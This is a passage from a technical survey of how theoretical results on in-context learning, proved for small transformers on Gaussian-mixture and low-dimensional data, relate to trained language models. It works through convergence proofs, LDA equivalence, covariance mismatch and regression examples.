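# Gaussian-mixture and low-dimensional models of in-context learning, and how far they apply to trained language models

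## What the theories assume, and what it would mean for them to apply

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Because the weights stay fixed, what the model learns from one prompt does not carry over to the next. The term dates from 2020, when Brown and colleagues described the ability in GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys the attempts to explain it since.

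Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many results about how in-context learning could work. Nearly all the proofs concern small networks that read lists of random numbers. Often the numbers are drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, or the tasks and inputs are low-dimensional. Whether the conclusions hold for a model trained on text is an empirical question, and it is hard to pose without knowing what the proofs assume and what it would mean for their conclusions to hold.

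### A prompt as a small dataset

Take a prompt made of film reviews:

> The jokes fell flat and the plot dragged. Label: negative
>
> A warm, funny film that I would gladly see again. Label: positive
>
> Two hours that I will never get back. Label:

A capable model continues with "negative". Each review that comes with its label is a demonstration, the last review is the query, and the rule that ties reviews to labels is the task. The prompt doesn't include the rule, so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations, as it would if the labels had marked short and long sentences instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the prompt as temporary data for a fixed network.

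The network these theories study is almost always a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, using a step called attention to let one token influence another.

Attention works as follows. For each token the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector by multiplying the token's vector with three weight matrices, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$. It scores every pair of tokens by the inner product of one token's query vector with the other's key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and each token then adds to itself the average of all the value vectors, weighted by those shares. With the tokens as columns of a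 matrix $E$, and a fixed scaling number $\rho$, the whole operation is

$$f(E) = E + W^V E \cdot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W^K E)^\top W^Q E}{\rho}\right).$$

(Attention's query vectors have nothing to do with the query of a prompt. Every token has a query vector, while only the unlabelled input is the query.)

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. No major language model works exactly like this, but the change makes the algebra tractable. Suppose each demonstration is a single column, with an input vector $x_i$ on top and its label $y_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, underneath. The query column has a zero where its label would go. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, fix a few blocks of the weight matrices at 0 or 1, after which a one-layer linear transformer with $N$ demonstrations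 predicts

$$\hat y = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W\, x_{\text{query}}.$$

The model gives each demonstration the score $x_i^\top W x_{\text{query}}$ and weights its label by that score. Training only has to learn the matrix $W$. Frei and Vardi point out that the same formula describes a linear classifier after one step of gradient descent from zero, with $W$ as a learned correction to the step. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the error.

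They fix those blocks because a product of trainable matrices makes the training problem non-convex, so it may have many local minima where gradient descent can stop. This simplification can limit how far a result applies. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) proves that a longer test prompt always lowers the error in its linear model, and attributes this to linear attention averaging its inputs. It leaves open whether the same is true of other architectures.

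### The standard set-up

Most of the theory follows a training procedure that goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022). Each prompt uses a new random task, such as a vector $w$ of 20 Gaussian numbers. The input vectors $x_i$ also have 20 Gaussian entries, and their labels are $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The network receives the labeled pairs and a query, its prediction is compared with the query's true label, and its weights are adjusted a little. After a very large number of prompts, the weights are frozen and the network is tested on a task it was not trained on.

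Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from random weights, without any text. Because $w$ changes with every prompt, memorising answers doesn't help, and the network can improve only by learning a general procedure for getting from pairs to predictions. This task, linear regression, is a good test because statisticians already know the best procedures for it, so researchers can compare the network with them.

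Theories of classification usually assume that the data come from a Gaussian mixture, in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points centred on its own mean. A cloud's covariance describes how far the points spread along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Frei and Vardi place the two class means at opposite points, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, choose $\mu$ at random on a sphere for each task, and give both clouds the covariance $\Lambda$. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, allow means that are not opposite, provided both are equally far from the origin, measured in units of the clouds' spread.

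The best classifier for two equally common clouds of the same shape is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It predicts $+1$ when

$$(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})^\top \Lambda^{-1} x_{\text{query}} + \tfrac12\big(\mu_{-}^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu_{-} - \mu_{+}^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu_{+}\big) > 0.$$

The equal-distance condition of Shen, Zhou and colleagues makes the second term vanish, so the network never has to compute it.

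A small example shows what the inverse covariance does. Let the means be $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(-1.5, -1.5)$, and let the clouds have variance 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The query is $(4, -1)$. Its inner product with the plain difference of means, $(3, 3)$, is $12 - 3 = 9$, which points to the positive class. LDA first divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which gives $(1/3, 3)$ and a score of $4/3 - 3 \approx -1.7$, so it picks the negative class. LDA is right because the first coordinate is much noisier, with a standard deviation of 3. A value of 4 there is weaker evidence for the positive class than $-1$ along the second coordinate is for the negative class.

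This closely resembles the linear-attention formula. With balanced labels and many demonstrations, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches half the difference of the means, so the network makes the same decisions as LDA if $W$ is proportional to $\Lambda^{-1}$. LDA with the true means and covariance is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no predictor has a lower error when the data follow the assumed distribution.

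The network also needs $\Lambda$. In 20 dimensions a mean has 20 numbers and a covariance has 210, and Shen, Zhou and colleagues note that a single layer can average the demonstrations but can hardly estimate a covariance from them. They therefore give every task the same covariance. Under this assumption of known covariance, training can store the shape of the clouds in the weights, and the prompt only has to supply the means. For film reviews and legal contracts, the assumption would mean that the two kinds of text vary in exactly the same pattern around different centres, which nobody believes literally.

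### Three things that can be low-dimensional

When the covariance is known, the model can store it in its weights and use the prompt to infer what is specific to the task. Many low-dimensional theories make a similar division. But "low-dimensional" can describe the tasks, the inputs or the network's internal states, and a result about one of these does not carry over to the others.

A family of tasks is low-dimensional when a few numbers are enough to specify each task. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, study regression tasks whose weight vectors have the form $w = U\beta$. The matrix $U$ is the same for all tasks and spans a shared task subspace, which contains every $w$, while $\beta$ holds the $r$ numbers that distinguish one task from another. The inputs may still vary in all $d$ dimensions. For example, reviewers might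 know a hundred facts about each film but care only about pace and humour, so two numbers would describe each reviewer's preferences. If the model has learned $U$ in training, it only has to infer those two numbers from the prompt, rather than a hundred.

Inputs are low-dimensional when the data occupy a thin part of the space. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but a single angle determines the picture, so the photographs lie along a curve. Such a curve or curved surface is called a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts all inputs on a manifold and lets the task be any sufficiently smooth function on it, so tasks can be far more complicated than those described by a pair of numbers.

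The third sense concerns activations, the vectors that a network computes as it runs. A model might represent its estimate of the current task in a few directions of its 4,096-dimensional activation space. But a network trained on tasks with only two free parameters could instead spread its estimate over every direction. Conversely, a model that chooses among three languages to translate into could represent that choice along two directions, whatever the dimension of its inputs. Tang and colleagues say that their regression analysis does not prove how a transformer works inside. They use it to derive a hypothesis about activations, which they test by intervening in language models.

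### Why theorists assume this much

The reasons are mostly mathematical. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (Liu and Yang, 2026) studies prompts that mix labelled and unlabelled inputs from several Gaussian clouds, and it assumes that their shared covariance is isotropic, so every cloud is a round ball. The paper makes this assumption for tractability and cites others that do the same. The covariance then has one parameter instead of 210, and the best rule is to choose the nearest mean. The assumption is also crucial for obtaining closed-form update rules, which give each step of the network's computation an exact formula that can be used in a proof. This mathematical convenience is not evidence that a language model's internal vectors form round balls.

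Rysmakhanov and colleagues argue that simple models are also scientifically useful because they make explicit which statistics of the prompt an architecture can use. For a language model that reads film reviews, it is hard even to list the statistics it might use.

The manifold assumption is at least a simplification of something people have observed. Shen, Hsu and colleagues point to measurements of image and language datasets that suggest a low-dimensional structure. Assuming that the inputs lie exactly on a smooth manifold is still an idealisation.

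Authors choose their letters independently, and the clashes are bad enough to cause real misreadings. The table fixes one meaning for each.

| Letter | Meaning | Other usage |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | number of coordinates in an input | Shen, Hsu and colleagues write $D$, and use $d$ for the intrinsic dimension |
| $r$ | the low dimension, of a task subspace or a manifold | |
| $B$ | number of training tasks | $\Gamma$ in Shen, Hsu and colleagues, $n$ in Rysmakhanov and colleagues |
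| $N$ | demonstrations in a training prompt | $\ell$ in Rysmakhanov and colleagues, $n$ in Shen, Hsu and colleagues |
| $M$ | demonstrations in a test prompt | Liu and Yang use $M$ for unlabelled inputs |
| $K$ | unlabelled inputs in a prompt | often the key matrix of attention |
| $\Lambda$ | covariance in training | $\Sigma$ in Liu and Yang |
| $\Gamma$ | covariance at test, where it differs | the trained weights in Rysmakhanov and colleagues |

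### How a language model differs

In the film prompt, one demonstration takes up a dozen or so tokens, and its label is a separate token further along. The model has to infer which words belong together, what they mean and where the label is. In the synthetic prompt, the theorist has already done this by giving each demonstration one column, with the label directly beneath its input. The labels $+1$ and $-1$ also have no prior meaning, whereas a language model has learned associations with the word "negative" from its training text.

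Training differs just as much. A synthetic network is trained on thousands of prompts from one family of tasks and tested on tasks from the same family. A language model learns to predict text that nobody wrote to teach it how to label reviews. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) regard in-context learning in these two settings as different phenomena with the same name, and support this with measurements on LLaMA-7B. Most of the theory concerns the synthetic kind. Of the five studies that Zhou and colleagues list under regression function learning, four used specially designed models.

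The theories also differ from language models in depth. Many proofs cover a single layer, and Liu and Yang use four, while language models have dozens. A limit proved for one layer need not apply to a deeper network. Proofs that construct a deeper network by hand show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked seven general theories of what transformers can compute, none of them about Gaussian mixtures, against trained networks. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, and they attribute many of the failures to hand-made constructions that training need not reach. Pretrained language models also behaved differently from small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch, so even a good theory of the small ones would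 not have fully described the pretrained models.

Finally, the standard proofs treat demonstrations as independent random draws from the task, but people who write prompts choose their examples. The linear-attention formula sums over the demonstrations, so their order does not affect its answer. Language models read demonstrations in sequence, and they are highly sensitive to order, according to earlier work that Shen, Mishra and Khashabi cite.

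### What it would mean for a result to apply

None of these differences settles whether the theories apply to trained language models, because a conclusion can hold even when the assumptions used to prove it don't. How much of a theory must hold for trained models depends on the claim.

The most ambitious claim is that the language model runs the same algorithm as the small transformer. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi define this precisely for algorithms that update a model's weights. Such an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning if, after it trains the model on the demonstrations, the updated model given only the query produces the same output as the original model given the demonstrations and the query. This must hold for every choice of demonstrations and query, so one mismatch refutes the claim. For instance, full-batch gradient descent ignores the order of the examples, so it cannot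 be equivalent to in-context learning in a model whose answers change with the order. Even a perfect match would not show that the model runs the algorithm, because two procedures can agree on every output while using different steps. Predicting which unusual inputs will make the model fail would require knowing the algorithm itself. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), theorists have not settled why in-context learning works, even for the classes of functions on which it reportedly succeeds.

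A weaker claim is that the theory predicts the rate at which a language model's error falls, though the constant in front may differ from the small transformer's. If a theorem gives an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, four times as many demonstrations should halve it. Someone deciding how many labelled examples to collect could use this rule without knowing the mechanism, but the rule reveals little about the mechanism, since almost any method that averages independent samples improves at this rate. Testing the rule requires a wide range of prompt lengths, because many curves look alike over a short range.

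The weakest claim is that an effect has the same direction in a trained model as in the theory, for example that more demonstrations help or that a mismatch in covariance hurts. Confirming this is stronger evidence for a theory when the direction is surprising. Nearly every theory predicts that more demonstrations help, so observing it supports none of them in particular. Liu and Yang's analysis suggests that unlabelled reviews in the prompt should improve the model's labels, which is less obvious, so confirming it would count for more.

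A single change of architecture can move a result from one level to another. Rysmakhanov and colleagues derive a formula for the full distribution of their model's output, and it closely matches linear-attention networks that they trained in full. With standard softmax attention they report only qualitatively related behaviour, still in a small network on synthetic data.

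## Proofs for Gaussian mixtures with a known covariance

For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, Shen, Zhou and colleagues prove that gradient descent brings a one-layer linear transformer to one particular weight matrix, and that with this matrix the network does nearly what LDA does when it has the true covariance. This is stronger than showing only that suitable weights exist, as some theories of in-context learning do. The steps need little beyond the formula for a Gaussian density, and they show where the assumption of a known covariance is used.

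### The predictor and its training tasks

The predictor is the linear-attention formula in which training adjusts only the $d \times d$ matrix $W$, now passed through a sigmoid:

$$\hat y = \sigma\!\left(\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W x_{\text{query}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ converts the log-odds inside it into a probability, here the probability that the query belongs to the class $+1$. Log-odds of 0, 1 and $-3.5$ give probabilities of 50%, 73% and 3%. Because the output is a probability, the theory can set a stricter standard than correct labels, since an ideal network would also output the probability that the data justify.

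For each training task, Shen and colleagues draw the mean $\mu_-$ from a standard Gaussian and set $\mu_+ = \Lambda^{1/2}U\Lambda^{-1/2}\mu_-$, where $U$ is a random rotation or reflection. This rescales space so that the clouds are round, applies $U$ to the mean, and undoes the rescaling. Both means therefore have the same weighted length, $\mu_+^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu_+ = \mu_-^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu_-$. Each label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the covariance $\Lambda$ never changes. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over infinitely many tasks.

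### Why the loss has a single minimum

The vector $p = \frac2N\sum_i y_i x_i$ estimates the difference of the means. The log-odds are $\frac12 p^\top W x_{\text{query}}$, a sum of the $d^2$ products $p_j x_k$ weighted by the entries of $W$, up to the factor of $\frac12$. Training is therefore ordinary logistic regression with those products as inputs. As a function of the log-odds $z$, cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ for a positive label and $\log(1+e^{z})$ for a negative one. Both functions are convex in $z$, and $z$ is linear in $W$, so the loss on each prompt is convex in $W$, and so is the average over prompts.

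The loss also has no flat stretches. Its curvature along any direction $Z$ in the space of matrices is

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(z)\,(p^\top Z x_{\text{query}})^2\big],$$

where $\sigma'$, the slope of the sigmoid, is always positive. The squared term could vanish for every prompt only if $Z$ were zero, because $p$ and $x_{\text{query}}$ can land anywhere in space. So there is at most one minimum. To show that one exists, Shen and colleagues rule out a loss that keeps falling as $W$ grows. The clouds overlap, so a huge $W$ makes the network confidently wrong on some queries, and the cost of those mistakes has no upper limit.

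The argument would fail if training also adjusted the other blocks of the weight matrices.

### Where training ends, and how fast

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L(W) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\sigma(\tfrac12 p^\top W x_{\text{query}}) - \sigma((\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top\Lambda^{-1}x_{\text{query}})\big)\,p\,x_{\text{query}}^\top\Big].$$

The second sigmoid is the true probability of the label $+1$, as the LDA derivation below shows. If the training prompts were infinitely long, $p$ would equal $\mu_+-\mu_-$. Setting $W = 2\Lambda^{-1}$ would then make the two sigmoids agree on every prompt, so the gradient would be zero and the loss would be at its minimum.

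With $N$ demonstrations, $p$ is noisy for two reasons. The share of positive examples is rarely exactly one half, and the examples scatter around their means. Each kind of noise has a typical size of $1/\sqrt N$. A first, crude estimate therefore puts the minimum within order $1/\sqrt N$ of $2\Lambda^{-1}$. But both kinds of noise average to zero over prompts. When Shen and colleagues expand the condition $\nabla L = 0$ in powers of the noise, the terms of first order cancel and those of second order remain, which have size $1/N$. The minimum is

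$$W^* = 2(\Lambda^{-1} + G), \qquad \text{with every entry of } G \text{ of order } 1/N.$$

They have no closed formula for $G$, because the sigmoid gets in the way.

Gradient descent approaches $W^*$ at a linear rate, which in optimisation means that each step multiplies the error by at most some constant below one:

$$\|W^t - W^*\|_F^2 \le e^{-t/\kappa}\,\|W^0-W^*\|_F^2.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of an upper bound to a lower bound on the loss's curvature in the region around $W^*$ that extends to the starting point $W^0$. After about $2\kappa\log(N\|W^0-W^*\|_F)$ steps, the remaining optimisation error is at most $1/N$.

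The theorem gives the shape of the training curve but not the number of steps training takes. The proof's upper bound on the curvature is a sum of $d^2$ terms, and the proof shows only that the lower bound is positive, so training could take a hundred steps or a million. A bad initialization makes the lower bound smaller, because it must then also cover the region where the network's output probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the sigmoid is nearly flat.

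### The error on a new prompt

After training, the weights are frozen and the network receives a prompt with $M$ demonstrations of a new task. The labels must be balanced, the two means must have equal weighted length, and the covariance must still be $\Lambda$. The means and the query can otherwise be anything, including values that the training distribution would almost never produce.

Shen and colleagues measure the gap between the network's probability for $+1$ and the true one. On average the gap is at most of order

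$$\frac1N + \frac1{\sqrt M}.$$

Training and test prompt lengths affect the error differently because training averages over an unlimited number of prompts, so the noise in individual prompts cancels and leaves only the small bias $G$. At test time there is only one prompt, and its noise directly affects the prediction. More test demonstrations shrink only the second term, so a network trained on short prompts keeps some error however long the test prompt is.

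The bound also contains the slope of the sigmoid at the true log-odds. That slope is 0.25 for a query equally likely to belong to either class and about 0.03 at log-odds of 3.5, so the error is concentrated on ambiguous queries. The remaining constants sum contributions from all pairs of coordinates, and the theorem holds $d$ fixed while $N$ and $M$ grow, so it is of little use for a ten-example prompt with 4,096-dimensional tokens.

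### Finitely many training prompts

The infinite supply of training tasks also hides something. Rysmakhanov and colleagues drop it for a closely related model. Their inputs come from a single standard Gaussian, and a random unit vector $w$ sets the probability of a positive label at $\sigma(\beta w^\top x)$, where $\beta$ controls how reliable the labels are. The predictor has the same form, plus $d$ extra weights for the average label. They let the prompt length grow in proportion to $d$ and the number of training prompts $B$ in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights to fit. The network's log-odds for a new query then behave like

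$$a_1 C_\beta\, g + \xi\,\sqrt{\frac{a_2\, d}{2M} + (a_2-a_1^2)\,C_\beta^2}\,.$$

In this formula $g = w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ is the signal, $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, $C_\beta$ is a constant that depends on $\beta$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ summarise the trained weights. The factor $a_1C_\beta$ determines whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. The first term under the root is noise from the test prompt, and it shrinks as $M$ grows.

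The second does not. $a_2-a_1^2$ measures how far the trained matrix is from a multiple of the identity. With infinitely many training prompts it would be zero, because no direction in this problem is special. With a finite number, the matrix favors some directions by chance, and a longer test prompt does not remove this effect.

With too few training prompts, the loss may have no minimum. If some matrix classifies every training query correctly, doubling that matrix always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit unless a penalty restrains them. For purely random labels, the threshold below which this happens is about $2d^2$ prompts, or 800 when $d=20$, and informative labels raise it. Rysmakhanov and colleagues derive these results, partly by informal argument, from how the fit changes when they remove one prompt. Their simulations with 32 and 64 dimensions agree closely.

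### More than two classes

For $c$ classes, Shen and colleagues replace the label $\pm1$ with a list of $c$ numbers, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and the sigmoid with a softmax. The loss stays convex and gradient descent again converges at a linear rate, now to $c\Lambda^{-1}$ plus an error of order $c^2/N$. The factor $c$ appears because only about one demonstration in $c$ belongs to a given class, so the average over the whole prompt is that class's mean divided by $c$, and the weights have to multiply it by $c$ to recover the mean.

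The bound on the test error becomes $c^2/N + c^{3/2}/\sqrt M$. Taken literally, it implies that going from two classes to ten would require 125 times as many test demonstrations for the same bound, which looks too pessimistic. Each class mean is estimated from about $M/c$ demonstrations, so its noise is of order $\sqrt{c/M}$. In the detailed version of the theorem, the absolute values of the factors that multiply this noise in any one class probability sum to at most one half, for any number of classes. The leading term should then scale as $\sqrt{c/M}$, so five times as many classes would need about five times as many demonstrations.

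### The trained network as LDA

The claim that the network performs LDA rests on a short calculation. Suppose that the test clouds have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, a common covariance $\Gamma$ that may differ from $\Lambda$, and class frequencies $p_+$ and $p_-$. By Bayes' rule the true log-odds for an input $x$ are

$$\log\frac{p_+}{p_-} - \tfrac12(x-\mu_+)^\top\Gamma^{-1}(x-\mu_+) + \tfrac12(x-\mu_-)^\top\Gamma^{-1}(x-\mu_-).$$

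The term $x^\top\Gamma^{-1}x$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which happens only because both clouds have the same shape. What remains is

$$z = (\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top\Gamma^{-1}x + \tfrac12\big(\mu_-^\top\Gamma^{-1}\mu_- - \mu_+^\top\Gamma^{-1}\mu_+\big) + \log\frac{p_+}{p_-}.$$

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026) give the same formula in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*. Shen and colleagues' remark on mismatched test data has misprints in its quadratic term, which contains $\Lambda$ instead of $\Gamma$ and changes sign between two lines.

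The network's log-odds follow from its own formula. For long prompts the average of $y_ix_i$ tends to $p_+\mu_+-p_-\mu_-$, and with $W=2\Lambda^{-1}$ the result is

$$\hat z = 2(p_+\mu_+-p_-\mu_-)^\top\Lambda^{-1}x.$$

When $p_+=p_-=\frac12$ and $\Gamma=\Lambda$, this equals the first term of $z$. Ordinary LDA has to estimate both the means and the covariance from the demonstrations.

The other two terms of $z$ do not depend on $x$ and together form the intercept. The network cannot produce an intercept, because $\hat z$ is always zero at $x=0$. Balanced classes remove the term $\log(p_+/p_-)$, and equal weighted lengths remove the quadratic term. Without these assumptions, the network's predictions can be badly wrong even when the covariance is right.

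For one-dimensional clouds with variance 1 and means 3 and 1, the best boundary is at 2 and gives 84.1% accuracy. The network puts the boundary at 0, so it labels nearly every point positive and gets 57.9%. Centring the inputs before they reach the network would fix this case, but the layer does not do this itself.

Unbalanced labels cause a separate problem. If the means are opposite, $\mu_-=-\mu_+$, and 90% of the examples are positive, the direction of $\hat z$ is still correct, but the true log-odds are higher than the network's by $\log 9\approx2.2$. A query that the network gives a 27% probability of being positive then has a true probability of 77%. If the means are not opposite, imbalance also changes the direction of $\hat z$, because $p_+\mu_+-p_-\mu_-$ is no longer proportional to $\mu_+-\mu_-$.

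Gabet and colleagues prove that a single head of standard softmax attention, one copy of the attention operation, can represent $z$ in full, including the intercept. But their result is for a head trained on one fixed pair of clouds, so its weights can store the means as well as the covariance. It does not show that the same head could extract the means of a new task from the prompt.

### A different covariance at test time

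Suppose now that the classes are balanced and the means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so that the intercept is zero whatever the covariance. The only remaining difference between the network and the best classifier is the matrix in the middle:

$$\hat z = 2\mu^\top\Lambda^{-1}x, \qquad z = 2\mu^\top\Gamma^{-1}x.$$

Let $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, so the second coordinate is noisier, and let $\mu=(1,2)$ and the query be $(1,-1)$. The difference of the means is $(2,4)$, and dividing each entry by its variance gives $(2,1)$. The network's log-odds for class $+1$ are the inner product of this vector with the query, $2-1=1$, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. This is the correct probability if the test clouds also have covariance $\Lambda$.

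If we swap the variances, so that $\Gamma=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, the correct weights become $(0.5,4)$, the true log-odds are $0.5-4=-3.5$, and the true probability is 3%. The network still outputs 73%, because the average of $y_ix_i$ depends on the means, and $W$ still contains the original covariance.

One badly chosen query could exaggerate the damage, so it is worth computing the accuracy over all queries. The network predicts $+1$ when $\mu^\top\Lambda^{-1}x>0$. For a positive query this quantity is Gaussian with mean $\mu^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu$ and variance $\mu^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Gamma\Lambda^{-1}\mu$. By symmetry negative queries give the same result, so

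$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Gamma\Lambda^{-1}\mu}}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\mu^\top\Gamma^{-1}\mu}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. With swapped variances the first expression is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{4.25})=\Phi(0.97)$ and the second is $\Phi(\sqrt{4.25})=\Phi(2.06)$.

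| Test covariance | $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, as in training | $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability for the query | 73% | 73% |
| True probability | 73% | 3% |
| Network's accuracy | 92.1% | 83.4% |
| Best attainable accuracy | 92.1% | 98.0% |

The swap makes the task easier, because the means now lie furthest apart in the low-variance coordinate, but the network does worse. Its error rate is 16.6%, while the lowest possible is 2.0%. These figures already assume unlimited demonstrations and infinitely long training prompts, so more examples wouldn't help.

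The loss in accuracy depends on the means as well as the covariances. If the means were at $(1.5,0)$ and $(-1.5,0)$, the network and the best classifier would both use only the first coordinate, and the swapped covariance would not reduce accuracy. In the worked example, the ratio inside $\Phi$ is 47% of its best possible value. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard bound on such ratios, shows that no other pair of opposite means gives a lower percentage with these two covariances.

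Changing the units of the inputs leaves the network's predicted labels the same but distorts its confidence. If every input is doubled, the means double and the covariance becomes $4\Lambda$, but the true probabilities don't change. The network's log-odds are a product of two inputs, so they grow fourfold, and its probability for the query at 73% rises to 98%.

### The same requirement in linear regression

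The need for a fixed covariance first showed up in regression. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) studied the standard regression task, $y_i=w^\top x_i$, with inputs of covariance $\Lambda$. They trained both weight matrices of the linear-attention layer, which makes the loss non-convex, and proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) still reaches a global minimum.

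This only partly answers the worry that fixed blocks make the classification proof artificial. Zhang and colleagues start training from small weights with the unneeded blocks at zero, and the dynamics keep them there. This starting point has much of the effect of fixing the blocks, as Shen and colleagues do.

The trained network predicts

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\Lambda_N^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_ix_i\Big), \qquad \Lambda_N = \Lambda+\frac1N\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I,$$

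where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. (Zhang and colleagues use the letter $\Gamma$ for $\Lambda_N$, which has nothing to do with the test covariance.) As in classification, the weights hold roughly $\Lambda^{-1}$, but the matrix has another job here. In classification the average of $y_ix_i$ depends only on the means, and the inverse covariance tells the network which coordinates to trust. In regression the average tends to $\Lambda w$, a distorted copy of the answer, and multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ removes the distortion. One plain step of gradient descent from zero would leave the distortion in, and would be right only when $\Lambda$ is the identity.

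The regression formula also gives the correction for finite $N$ explicitly, whereas the classification proof only bounds it. When $\Lambda$ is the identity, the network multiplies every prediction by $1/(1+(d+1)/N)$. With 20 dimensions and 100 demonstrations per training prompt, the factor is 0.83. Shrinking a noisy estimate towards zero is sensible when the test prompt also has 100 demonstrations. But the factor is fixed in the weights, so the network also applies it to a prompt with a million demonstrations, and its squared error never falls below 3% of the variance of the labels.

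In general, the squared error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most order $1/M+1/N^2$. These terms are the squares of the $1/\sqrt M$ and $1/N$ terms in the classification bound, so the two theorems are consistent in how error depends on prompt length.

Zhang and colleagues then worked out which changes at test time the network tolerates. It copes with noisy labels. If the labels are a nonlinear function of the inputs, it comes close to the best linear approximation. The query may even come from a different distribution than the demonstrations, provided that there are many demonstrations. A change in the covariance of the demonstrations is another matter. If it is $\Gamma$, the average tends to $\Gamma w$ and the prediction to

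$$x_{\text{query}}^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Gamma w.$$

With the two covariances of the classification example, $\Lambda^{-1}\Gamma$ is $\mathrm{diag}(4,\tfrac14)$. For $w=(1,1)$ and the query $(1,-1)$, the true label is 0 and the network predicts 3.75. If all inputs grow by a factor $c$, the prediction is $c^2$ times too large, the same factor that inflated the classifier's log-odds. The classifier's predicted label stays the same because the sign does not change, but the regression prediction is wrong. Ordinary least squares avoids this error because it computes the covariance of the inputs from the prompt. So a network can match least squares on every prompt like those in training without running least squares.

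An obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during training. Zhang and colleagues gave every task a new diagonal covariance with independent random variances and proved that gradient flow again finds the global minimum. The network still predicts poorly at this minimum, because the layer has only one matrix for all tasks. In the limit of long prompts, it multiplies the contribution of a coordinate with variance $\lambda$ by $k\lambda$ for a fixed number $k$, when the right factor is always 1. The expected squared error is smallest when $k=\mathbb E[\lambda^2]/\mathbb E[\lambda^3]$. For variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1, this is $2/6$, so the average prediction is a third of the correct value. Tasks with large variances have the largest errors, so they lower $k$ and make predictions worse for the other tasks.

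The failure is specific to the single linear layer, which never multiplies one demonstration by another. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, larger transformers handled varied covariances better, though not perfectly. Depth also helps in theory. Kumano (2026) proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that when each task randomly rotates the clouds and their means, a linear transformer can approach the best possible error with at most as many layers as the covariance has distinct eigenvalues.

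## Proofs with noisy labels, deeper networks and softmax attention

The convergence proof of Shen, Zhou and colleagues assumes unlimited training tasks, correct labels, a single linear layer and a fixed covariance. Frei and Vardi train on a limited number of tasks and allow wrong labels in the test prompt. Kumano stacks several layers and lets each task rotate the clouds. Gabet and colleagues use softmax attention. In all three results, the weights still store information about the clouds, which limits the new prompts the network can handle.

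### A limited number of training tasks

Frei and Vardi train on $B$ tasks whose clouds lie so far apart that some matrix $W$ labels every training query correctly. The weights then grow without limit, as they do when Rysmakhanov and colleagues train on too few prompts, but the direction of $W$ settles. A theorem that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 covers every predictor that is linear in its weights, and it implies that gradient descent with small steps approaches the direction of the max-margin solution:

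$$W_{\text{MM}} = \arg\min_W \|W\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_\tau\,\hat\mu_\tau^\top W x_\tau \ge 1 \ \text{ for } \tau = 1,\dots,B.$$

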